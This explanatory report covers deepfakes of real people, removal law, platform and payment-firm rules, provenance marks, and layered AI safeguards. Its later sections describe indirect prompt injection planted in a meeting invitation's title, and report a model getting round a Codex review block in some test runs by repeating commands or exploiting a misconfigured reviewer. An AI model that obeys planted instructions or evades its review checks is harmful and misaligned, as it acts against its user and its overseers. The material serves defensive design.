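The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, a year after the Act became law. Platforms must give people a clear way to report intimate photos or videos of themselves shared without their consent. After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the material and any identical copies it knows of (FTC, 2026). The duty covers both real and AI-made material, so the platform does not have to determine which it is. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

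The councillor could use this procedure if someone posted a fake nude of her, but not for the picture of her taking banknotes in a restaurant, because that is not an intimate image, however damaging it is. The duty also does not cover the adapter that made the fake nude, because an adapter contains no photograph. She might get the sample pictures on its page removed while the file itself stayed available. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, so she may have to report a cropped version separately.

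In May the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no way for people to request removal. It told them that the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. The week before, the FTC had reminded 15 large companies, including Apple, Alphabet, Meta and X, of their duties.

A removal duty doesn't fit these companies well. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the Act can cover services that mainly provide a forum for material from users. A nudification site may send each picture only to the customer who ordered it. The woman in the picture then doesn't know it exists, and a request form doesn't help her until the customer posts the picture somewhere. The EU's December ban on the tools themselves applies before anyone makes the picture.

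Prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions more forcefully. In June 2026, US authorities seized two web addresses used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, including heads of state and legislators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. NCOSE called these the first domain seizures under the Act. A seizure makes a whole collection harder to reach at once, which individual requests could hardly do. Prosecution remains the main deterrent, because a seizure does not delete the files and the operators could try again at another address.

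### What social platforms' rules cover

Most fakes are not intimate images, and those posted on social networks come under the platforms' own rules. Gao and colleagues collected 2,518 web pages from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 platforms had explicit rules or measures for AI-generated content. Of these, 25 applied their existing rules to it, for example by adding AI to a ban on impersonation, and 18 had measures for disclosing or labelling it. Only five restricted AI-generated content that broke no other rule. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned it almost entirely.

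Extending existing rules makes sense because a platform sees the post but not the prompt or the model. A moderator who gets a complaint about the councillor's picture can judge whether it is a harmful deception without knowing which software made it. Labelling the picture as AI-generated does require knowing how it was made, and platforms learn this mainly from marks inside the file, which not every generator adds.

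Three of the platforms (Medium, Reddit and Patreon) also tried to limit access to harmful tools by prohibiting links to AI services or content elsewhere that would break their own rules. Reddit, for example, told users not to link to apps that make nude images of real people without consent. A platform can enforce such a rule without judging any picture, since it only has to recognise the address.

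People whose posts a platform wrongly removed or labelled had less protection. Thirteen platforms added labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal against a label on human-made work.

Gao and colleagues studied platforms' written rules, and they warn that practice may differ. X was among the platforms with published rules on AI-generated content, and about half a year later its own chatbot was posting millions of sexualised pictures. The survey predates the 48-hour duty, so some platforms have probably changed their procedures since.

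### Payment firms as censors

Social platforms publish their rules, but when a payment firm objects to something, the people affected may never learn which company objected or exactly what it demanded. Civitai referred only to "specialist payment partners". Its users could complain to Civitai, but it had not written the condition and could not waive it without risking its ability to take payments.

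The demands can also extend to material that is lawful or merely odd. Fansly, a subscription site where many people sell adult material, effectively banned furries, people who take on animal characters. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reported that Fansly blamed the ban on payment processors, which it said treat some of this content as simulated bestiality. Civitai's April rules covered hypnosis, and its May rules covered harmless fan art. A legislature would have to debate such bans in public and defend them in court.

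Card networks dispute that they make such decisions. In August 2025, during a controversy over video games, Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions on game sites and said "we allow all lawful purchases on our network" (*Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, 2025). It also requires merchants to have controls against unlawful purchases, including illegal adult content. Both accounts could be true, because a network may set a general rule about illegal material and a processor that fears losing its place on the network may apply that rule to much more. Mastercard's statement was about games, so it does not settle what happened at Civitai, where users still have nobody who accepts responsibility for the decision.

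There is also a serious case for letting payment firms intervene. Civitai hosted tens of thousands of models of real people, most of them women, through years of criticism, then removed them within weeks when it stood to lose card payments. The women could not have appealed to anyone either, and many would not have known that a model of them existed. Payment firms are also private companies, and it would be strange to require them to earn fees from a business they believe helps people abuse others.

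Payment firms are most justified in pressuring a site when the material is illegal, or when the person shown has not consented and the site refuses to act. Their case is weak for fan art and unusual fetishes, because they are enforcing a preference on people who cannot see the rule or challenge it. Much of the problem would disappear if payment firms published their conditions, told sites which material had broken them, and allowed an appeal before cutting off service.

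Payment firms could also set narrower conditions. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working with others in the industry on standards for verifying consent, which might let some likenesses return. With such a standard, a payment firm could require proof that an actor had agreed to an adapter trained on his face, instead of demanding that the site remove all likenesses of real people.

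## Names, tags and identifiers

A model hub has to find an adapter of an actor's face before it can demand proof that he agreed to it. The name is the obvious place to start, and names are used in three ways. People search for them to find things, filters check them for particular words to judge what something is, and programs use them, or identifiers such as web addresses, to fetch files.

A name can be useless for search and filtering but still work for loading an adapter. On Marlow, the invented image site, a user could upload an adapter of the town councillor's face as "Portrait 7". A search for the councillor would not find it and a name filter would not flag it, but a saved prompt that included "Portrait 7" would still load her face.

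### Names that escape a filter

Wang and colleagues read the names of the 23,947 listings in their study and found 66, fewer than 3 in 1,000, that disguised a sensitive word by changing its spelling. But the study's keyword search would have missed any listing that avoided the keywords in every field. The 66 presumably turned up because a tag or description used an ordinary word. If so, a filter that covered those fields could have found them too.

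A hub can add altered spellings to its list of banned words, but this causes more false alarms. A rule that matches "gun" anywhere in a name would also flag an adapter called "Gunnar". A word list can't catch a neutral name such as "Portrait 7". An uploader who uses a neutral name loses visitors who search the hub, but can send people a direct link instead. Users similarly relied on an outside index after Civitai banned depictions of real people.

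Trigger words are not much help either. About 77 per cent of the listings published them, with an average of 11 each, but many were barely related in meaning to what the model makes. Two of the three most common were "long hair" and "solo", which could apply equally to a non-pornographic adapter. Only about 12 per cent of the Hugging Face storage pages that held such models carried the site's "Not For All Audiences" warning tag.

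### Banned words as a defence against copying

Wang and colleagues found that four model makers had deliberately put 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The makers described this as an anti-theft measure. The odd text makes unauthorised copies easy to find with a search engine. If someone copies the whole description to a hub with strict political rules, the hub's filter may also block the copy.

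The researchers did not measure how often this happens. The phrases probably work best against automatic copying, because a copier who notices them can delete them. They can work only because a word filter reacts to a phrase regardless of context. A moderator who read the description would see at once that the phrases were irrelevant.

### The names ChatGPT would not accept

In late 2024, users discovered that the name "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT. 404 Media reported that any prompt containing the name produced an error message and ended the chat, even in the middle of a conversation. The error also appeared when users led ChatGPT to the name indirectly, which suggests that the block covered the model's output as well as the prompt.

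Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* listed six names with this effect. Most of the explanations were guesswork.

| Name | Who he is | Possible reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue for defamation over false statements from ChatGPT |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Complained of false information from ChatGPT |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard professor | None known; he had not threatened to sue or asked for a block |
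| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using EU privacy law to have his data deleted |
| David Faber | Unclear | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | A flag from OpenAI's privacy tools |

Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI confirmed the privacy flag on the name David Mayer but would not explain how the tools worked. The flag may have been meant for a theatre historian in Britain. He had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen member of Islamic State who sometimes used the same name. If OpenAI meant to protect the historian, its block repeated the watch lists' mistake by treating everyone called David Mayer as one person.

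A block on a name can have both a high false alarm rate and a high miss rate. Suppose Marlow blocks the councillor's name to prevent fake pictures of her. In one month, 1,000 requests contain the name, but only 10 of them are harmful, and most of the rest concern other people who share it. Another 30 harmful requests use an uploaded photograph of her without her name. The block misses 30 of the 40 harmful requests, a miss rate of 75 per cent, and turns away 990 harmless ones.

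Shibu (2024) reported that some experts also saw a possible security weakness in the ChatGPT blocks. For instance, someone could have put a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it, much as the model makers use banned phrases.

OpenAI had lifted the block on Mayer's name by 2 December 2024, but Shibu reported the next day that other names still caused errors. In April 2025, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) found that ChatGPT still refused to discuss Turley but answered at length about Nina Jankowicz, who had led a US government board on disinformation. The group contrasted this with ChatGPT's claim to be neutral. Political bias is an unlikely explanation, since the same kind of block had applied to the names of an Australian mayor and an Italian privacy expert.

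OpenAI now describes a narrower remedy than blocking whole names. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people covered by some privacy laws can ask the company to keep certain personal information out of answers, for example because it is inaccurate or no longer appropriate. It is unclear whether any of the old blocks on whole names remain. Removing one false claim about Brian Hood does much less damage than blocking the name for everyone who shares it, but it is harder because the system has to work out which Brian Hood a user means and recognise the claim however the model words it.

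### Meta's use of Instagram usernames

Only one Instagram account can have a given username at a time, so a username avoids the problem of namesakes and makes it easy to tell an image generator which person to depict.

Meta released its image model Muse Image on 7 July 2026. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* explained that a user could mention a public Instagram account in a prompt, and Meta AI would use photos from the profile to generate a new picture of the person. The user did not need to have a photo of the person or get their consent. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a test in which a CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her.

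The feature was on by default for adults' public accounts, and Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness. *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* (Bradbury, 2026) explained that users could opt out by turning off two switches in Instagram's settings, one for posts and one for short videos. Opting out did not remove pictures that others had already made. Bradbury thought that only making the whole account private came close to full protection, but that would be difficult for a councillor who uses her profile to reach voters.

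The default matters because many people never change a setting, or never hear of it. If 2 per cent of a million account holders changed this one, an opt-out rule would leave 980,000 of them available to strangers, while an opt-in rule would leave 20,000. Even a well-publicised setting would have been a poor record of consent, because a username identifies an account, not a face, and profiles often include pictures of friends and relatives who have no say over the account's settings.

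Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the consumer organisation Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to require people's consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

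Those protections did not address the complaint about consent. The pirate picture was not violent, sexual or defamatory, but the colleague might still have refused if the reporter had asked. Software also has trouble recognising defamation. A picture of the councillor taking an envelope of banknotes is defamatory if the scene is false, and software cannot determine that from the prompt or her profile.

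Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launch. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company wrote that it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, reported that SAG-AFTRA had called anything short of a clear opt-in unacceptable and welcomed the withdrawal.

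Muse Image still accepts uploaded photos, so a user can save a picture from the councillor's profile and upload it. But the withdrawal was worth doing, because the extra step will put off some casual users and Meta no longer supplies the photographs itself.

### Names that programs fetch

A person who opens "Portrait 7" and sees a landscape knows that something is wrong, but a program will often load whatever file the name leads to. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the file names and identifiers of the models in their study and found 1,102 projects that used 216 of the models.

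Letting people reuse the names of retired models is dangerous because a program that loads a model by its old name may get the new owner's file without any error message. If the hub attaches reviews or staff approval to the name, they also carry over to the new owner's file.

A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a name that someone has used. This takes the hub little effort but can inconvenience honest users. Someone who deletes an account by mistake may have to prove that the name was theirs, and people can hoard attractive names by registering them early. The hub can also make impersonation harder by verifying who is behind an account. This requires staff to check documents and settle disputes, and it deters makers who have good reasons to use a pseudonym. Verification also doesn't show whether a model is safe.

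A program can identify a model file by its hash instead of its name. A programmer records the hash of an approved file, and the program can then reject any download whose hash doesn't match. A stranger who had taken over the name could not get a different file past this check. However, a corrected version of the model also has a different hash, so the program would reject a safety fix until somebody approved it and updated the record. Someone also has to examine the original file, because a matching hash shows only that the download is the same file.

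Digital signatures make updates easier. The maker signs each version with a secret key, and the program accepts any file with a valid signature from that key. But anyone who steals the key can sign files that the program will accept. Batzolis and colleagues list exposed keys as a risk and note that many models have no integrity check because no signing standard is widely adopted.

It is also unsafe for a site to treat an identifier as a password. If the addresses of Marlow's unpublished pictures followed an obvious pattern, a stranger could guess one. Long random addresses would make guessing impractical, but anyone who received a link could forward it. Marlow therefore needs to have visitors log in and check that each one has permission to see the picture.

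### Recognising people and makers without names

A hub can look for signs that the same people are behind differently named models. Wang and colleagues built a network that connected each model to its maker's account and to the outside links in its description. Two models belonged to the same group if a chain of connections joined them. After excluding groups linked only by a shared account, they were left with 398 groups containing 5,090 models.

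The largest group had 668 models on three hubs, and two shared documents connected 98.5 per cent of them. One was an order form with prices for new models, and the other showed 914 completed commissions. A filter that examined each name separately could not have revealed this business. The method can also connect strangers, for example if they link to the same popular guide, so a hub should check what the shared link is before it suspends anyone.

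To recognise a person without a name, a service can compare the face in a picture with faces on file. This becomes less reliable as the file grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and that it compares each new face with 10,000 people. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

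With a million people on file, the chance that the service flags a picture of someone who is not on file rises to about 63 per cent.

A consent register would need some way of recognising people, and it could avoid most of these errors by checking only uploaders' claims of consent. CAA argued that nobody should use a person's name, likeness or voice "without clear, documented consent", and that artists should be able to set their own terms. A register could store those terms. When an uploader claims that an actor has approved an adapter, the hub could look up the actor's entry and compare the adapter's sample pictures with his face alone. That takes one comparison per picture instead of a million, but it would miss an adapter whose uploader never mentions the actor.

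The register would also hold many faces and identity documents, which thieves would want. The Decoder expected Meta's feature to raise questions under European rules on biometric data, and a register of faces would probably raise them too. The register's operator would also have to decide whether a missing entry counts as consent. If it does, people who have never heard of the register would be in the same position as Instagram users were in July. If it doesn't, a cartoonist would need permission to mock a president, unless the rules exempt satire and somebody decides which pictures qualify.

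## Provenance labels and other data carried in files

Besides the image, a picture file usually holds other data, which can include a caption, the place where the photograph was taken, the name of the software that made the file and a provenance label. This data normally stays in the file when someone renames it. Recipients can use it to find out whether AI made the picture. An AI system that receives the file may read the data as text and act on it, which gives strangers a way to influence the system.

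### How a signed record works

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin, in a format developed by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose ChatGPT generates the picture of the town councillor taking an envelope of banknotes. OpenAI's software writes a short record with details such as the tool and the date. It calculates a hash of the picture, adds the hash to the record, signs the record with OpenAI's secret key and stores the signed record in the file.

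Anyone with suitable software can check the record. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, so it detects a change to even one pixel. It also uses OpenAI's public key to confirm that the matching secret key produced the signature, and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted companies. If someone edits the record to name a camera instead of ChatGPT, the signature no longer matches.

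The signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record. The picture looks the same without the record, and the file then resembles the billions that never had one.

### How an invisible watermark differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID changes the pixels themselves, by amounts too small to notice. A simpler watermark shows why this kind of signal can survive damage. A secret key selects 10,000 pairs of pixels, and the generator slightly lightens the first pixel in some of them. In an unmarked picture, the first pixel would be the lighter one in about 5,000 pairs, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 150. A count of 5,500 is therefore overwhelming evidence of a watermark. If compression spoils much of the pattern and lowers the count to 5,200, the watermark is still detectable, because only about one unmarked picture in 30,000 would score that high.

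A detector that accepts 5,200 finds more damaged watermarks than a stricter one, but it would produce about 30 false alarms on a million unmarked pictures. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed rule, but its detector involves the same compromise.

A watermark carries much less information than a signed record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes C2PA as the source of detailed context and SynthID as a signal that can remain when the metadata is lost. OpenAI puts both in images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and since July it has also put SynthID in supported audio.

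### From the generator to the social network

The user who made the councillor's picture might crop it in an editing program. A program that supports C2PA can add its own signed record and keep OpenAI's as part of the file's history. Other programs may save the picture without any record, or keep the old one even though its hash no longer matches the picture. If the user takes a screenshot instead, the new file won't contain OpenAI's record. The watermark may survive the screenshot, although cropping, compression and added noise can weaken it.

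When the user posts the picture, the social network may convert it to a smaller file and discard the metadata. Networks have good reason to remove some metadata, because a photo's stored location can reveal where somebody lives. A network could check the signed record before discarding it and display its own label. But Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

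A network may also put its label where few people look. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with one video from OpenAI's Sora. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube added a notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

### How often platforms add labels

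One video isn't enough to measure how often a platform succeeds, but Indicator ran two larger tests on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the later test, which used material Indicator made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
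| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%); Pinterest did best, with 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about 50%; TikTok about a third; Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two tests. In October, TikTok had labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool.

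These averages depend heavily on which tools the testers used. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI material correctly in March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Meta did not seem to be attaching C2PA metadata to pictures from its meta.ai site, so platforms had no C2PA record to read. A platform that labelled everything from two companies and nothing from a third would have scored 67 per cent if each company's tools had supplied a third of the posts. Indicator found that the device used for the upload mattered too.

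AI Forensics, the Paris nonprofit that also tested Grok, examined posts that appeared in search results in 2025. Of the TikTok posts with AI imagery, more than 80 per cent came from accounts that specialise in automated AI content, and about half were labelled. On Instagram, 23 per cent were labelled, but that was only three posts out of 13. Such surveys count only the AI images that researchers recognise, so they may miss the most convincing ones.

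### What a missing label means

OpenAI promises both marks in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and acknowledges that no single solution to provenance exists. The card gives no figure for how often either mark survives editing or posting. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists provenance among the subjects of the newer card for Images 2.6.

Anyone can upload an image or a supported audio file to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for both signals. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. The file may have lost its marks, or it may come from an older OpenAI product that never added them, another company's model, or an open-weight model whose user switched the marking off.

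A missing label is only weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-made. If 300 of 1,000 pictures on a network are AI-made and the network labels a third of those, 200 of the 900 unlabelled pictures are AI-made. The missing label therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 30 per cent to 22 per cent. It means even less for a deliberate fake, because the maker has a reason to remove the marks or choose a tool that doesn't add them.

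A positive result also has limits. OpenAI warns that a detected signal does not show that a picture is accurate, unedited or in its proper context, and does not identify who made it. Sharpening a real photograph with an AI tool can add a mark to it. If the councillor really had taken a bribe, she could then point to the mark and call the photograph a fake.

OpenAI's checker is not designed to recognise other companies' output, so a journalist who doesn't know which tool made a picture may have to try several checkers. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS searched in August 2026 for public checkers from 13 companies. Seven companies did not appear to have one, and only one of the other six had a checker that recognised every image from its own generator.

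### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-made images, audio, video and text. Deployers must disclose that deepfakes are AI-made. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that generated a realistic picture of the councillor would have to disclose that it was AI-made, but a private individual generally would not, because the Act does not count personal use as deployment.

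These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Jarovsky writes that providers whose systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marks. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

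Article 50 exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. A provider that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the Commission's voluntary code by the end of July. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. Common EU technical standards for marking and detection were still being prepared on 2 December, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Providers therefore must mark their output before they know exactly what the standards will require.

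Text is the hardest material to mark, because people can copy the words without the file. A model can leave a statistical pattern by slightly favouring certain words. But a short message contains few words for a detector to examine, and rewriting can remove the pattern. OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had also set out how it would mark Claude's text.

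California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It applies to publicly accessible generators with more than one million monthly users and also places duties on companies further along the pipeline, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains.

| Who | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the generator | Machine-readable marks: from 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones | From 2 August 2026: hidden marks, the option of a visible mark, and a free public detector |
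| Organisation that uses the generator | Disclose deepfakes and some text, from 2 August 2026 | Keep the hidden marks working if it licenses the system |
| Large online platform | No separate duty | Detect provenance data and show it to users, from 1 January 2027 |
| Site that offers generators for use or download | No separate duty | Not knowingly offer systems that lack the hidden marks, from 1 January 2027 |
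| Camera maker | No duty | Let users include provenance data in what they record, from 1 January 2028 |

The duty on large platforms matters most for the councillor, because a mark is of little use to her neighbours if the network where they see the picture removes it or doesn't display it. Article 50 does not require a network to preserve or display a mark that somebody else added.

The California law requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the hidden marks. This works well for an API, where the provider can cut off access, but revoking the licence for a downloaded model leaves the file on the user's computer. State authorities can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

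The California rules may also change. In August, legislators were considering a bill, SB 1000, that would remove the one-million-user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible mark. The state Senate had passed it 33 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

### When file data acts as instructions

Suppose a councillor's office uses an AI assistant to manage her diary and send email. A stranger sends her a meeting invitation with an order to the assistant in the title field. The calendar stores the title correctly, like any other untrusted data. When the councillor asks what she is doing on Thursday, the software combines her question, the operator's instructions and the diary entries into one text for the model. The model may then treat the stranger's order as something the councillor wants done.

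This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as possible routes. A picture's caption can be another if the software passes it to the model.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. An agent that connects to outside services reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it. The service's owner writes that description and may be able to change it after a customer has approved the connection.

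Content Credentials can contain free text too, and a valid signature shows who signed the text but not whether it is safe for a model to read. Deleting all metadata would protect the assistant from hostile captions but also destroy the provenance record. It would be better for ordinary software to check the signature and give the model only a fixed result, such as "AI-generated, signed by OpenAI".

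Models have become much better at ignoring such instructions. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, so about 1 in 480 succeeded, compared with 1 in 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted improper instructions on a simulated message board that the models could find while browsing. Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions.

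The security company Gray Swan found a higher failure rate in a test using 1,810 attacks involving coding, tools and control of a computer. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario at 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the rate in OpenAI's own test, Astra's figure would have been about 3 per cent. The two tests used different attacks, and neither measures how often real attackers succeed, but even the better result gives an attacker reason to keep sending invitations.

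### Keeping untrusted text away from permissions

A model can't reliably ignore every hidden instruction, but designers can limit what happens when it obeys one. They can do this by separating privileges, so that one component reads untrusted text and only a different component, which never reads that text, can take actions.

For the councillor's diary, one model could read the invitation without being able to send email or open other files. It would fill in a form with a date, a start time and a room from a fixed list. Ordinary code would reject anything that didn't fit. A separate component with permission to change the diary would receive only the completed form. The title could still appear on the councillor's screen. A hostile title might cause the first model to enter the wrong time, but the form would have no field for requesting her private messages.

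This protection weakens if the form has a box for a summary, because the summary may repeat the stranger's instruction. Some jobs require free text. For example, an assistant that answers email has to understand what people wrote, so the designer has to restrict its actions as well.

Darapaneni and colleagues call this action control. Like ordinary access control, it governs which data a system may read, but it also governs what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. It applies at the moment the system acts. For example, code outside the model could let the assistant reply to the sender of an email but block messages to anyone else. The reply could still reveal private information to a hostile sender, so the assistant should also have access only to the private files it needs for the job.

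A second model can judge actions that are too varied for fixed rules. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, another model evaluates certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and blocks those it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested how its models react to a block, GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting tried to get round it in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3 per cent it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. Astra made no such attempts, but a designer should still keep the review settings where the working model can't change them.

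OpenAI also gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, this policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it.

The policy is a set of instructions to the model, so an attack that misleads the model may also stop it from asking for approval. A payment system that sends money only after the councillor presses a button does not depend on the model's judgement. She still has to read what she is approving, and she is unlikely to do that carefully if the assistant asks her 100 times a day. Designers therefore have reason to limit these requests to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to people she has never written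 to.

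## How much protection several layers add up to

The councillor's assistant now has three safeguards against a hostile meeting invitation. Its model usually ignores hidden instructions, the form has no field for them, and no payment goes through until she presses a button. An attack on her bank account has to get past all three, so together they should protect her better than any one alone, but it is harder to say how much better. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that "nobody says what a layer is worth", although everyone recommends several.

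In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out two extreme cases for ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10 per cent of the time, as often as one would alone.

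### Three estimates for the same two checks

Suppose that Marlow's prompt check and output check each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both checks is the product of the two miss rates:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

Independence means that the output check does just as well on requests that the prompt check missed as on any others. In practice, a request that gets past one check is often more likely to get past the other. The correlation between the misses, r, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same requests. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered safeguards, gives an exact formula for two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

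m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the result for independent misses, and the second is the extra overlap. With a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 per cent

The combined miss rate is nearly seven times what it would be if the two checks failed independently, because the output check misses about a third of what the prompt check let through, instead of a twentieth.

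Another way to describe shared failure is as a common-cause failure, one fault that makes several layers fail together. For example, a bad software update might disable both checks. Let g be the probability that such a fault is present when a harmful request arrives. In the worst case, every request then gets through. The rest of the time, the checks miss requests independently. If g is 1 per cent, the total is at most:

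g + (1 − g) × m₁m₂ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent

This is an upper limit because a faulty check might still catch something. Adding more layers makes the product smaller, but the limit never falls below g. Marlow could not use this formula to show that less than 0.5 per cent of harmful requests got through by improving its checks alone. It would first have to make common faults rarer.

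### Adding what no check reads

These estimates assume that every harmful item reaches both checks. Eslamimehr's formulas have no term for coverage, but the same reasoning extends to it. Let u be the share of harmful traffic that enters through surfaces no check reads, such as Marlow's tags and usernames. All of that share gets through, and the 1.25 per cent limit applies to the rest. If u is 3 per cent, the total is at most:

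u + (1 − u) × 0.0125 = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 per cent

The table shows how this upper limit would change if Marlow made one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Harmful items that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Halve the miss rates of both checks | 403 |
| Add a third check that misses 5 per cent | 398 |
| Halve the chance of a common-cause failure | 373 |
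| Halve the traffic that no check reads | 273 |

Even if both checks were perfect whenever they worked, 397 items could still get through. Marlow would gain much more by extending its text filter to tags than by putting the same effort into tuning its existing filters.

This conclusion depends on unread fields carrying 3 per cent of harmful traffic. If they carried only 0.1 per cent, they would account for 10 of about 135 missed items, and Marlow should work on common-cause failures first. The share can also change as users adapt. Better checks on prompts and pictures give someone who wants to publish a false accusation more reason to put it in a tag. If the share rose to 10 per cent, about 11 per cent of harmful items would get through despite the better checks.

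### Why real layers fail together

Eslamimehr describes independence between layers as a goal engineers cannot take for granted, because layers often share training data, base models, policy definitions or infrastructure. If Marlow trains both checks on the same examples, neither will have been trained on the kinds of pictures missing from those examples.

Checks that share a policy can all miss the same content even when they work perfectly. Suppose Marlow's rules define a harmful fake as one that is sexual or violent. The picture of the councillor taking banknotes is neither, so both checks pass it. A third check based on the same rules would pass it too.

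Using one vendor for both checks creates other shared faults. OpenAI's free classifier checks for hate only in text, so a site that ran it on both uploads and finished pictures would not check the images for hate at either stage. If the vendor's service goes down and Marlow's software lets requests through whenever a check doesn't respond, both layers fail at once. A single setting can also disable both layers. For example, if one switch turns off all filtering for trusted accounts, someone who steals a trusted user's password faces no filters.

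Separate teams don't necessarily make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately for the same task did not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models and found substantial common failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that replaces its checks with better ones may therefore get less extra protection from the second check than it expects.

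### What happens when researchers measure the overlap

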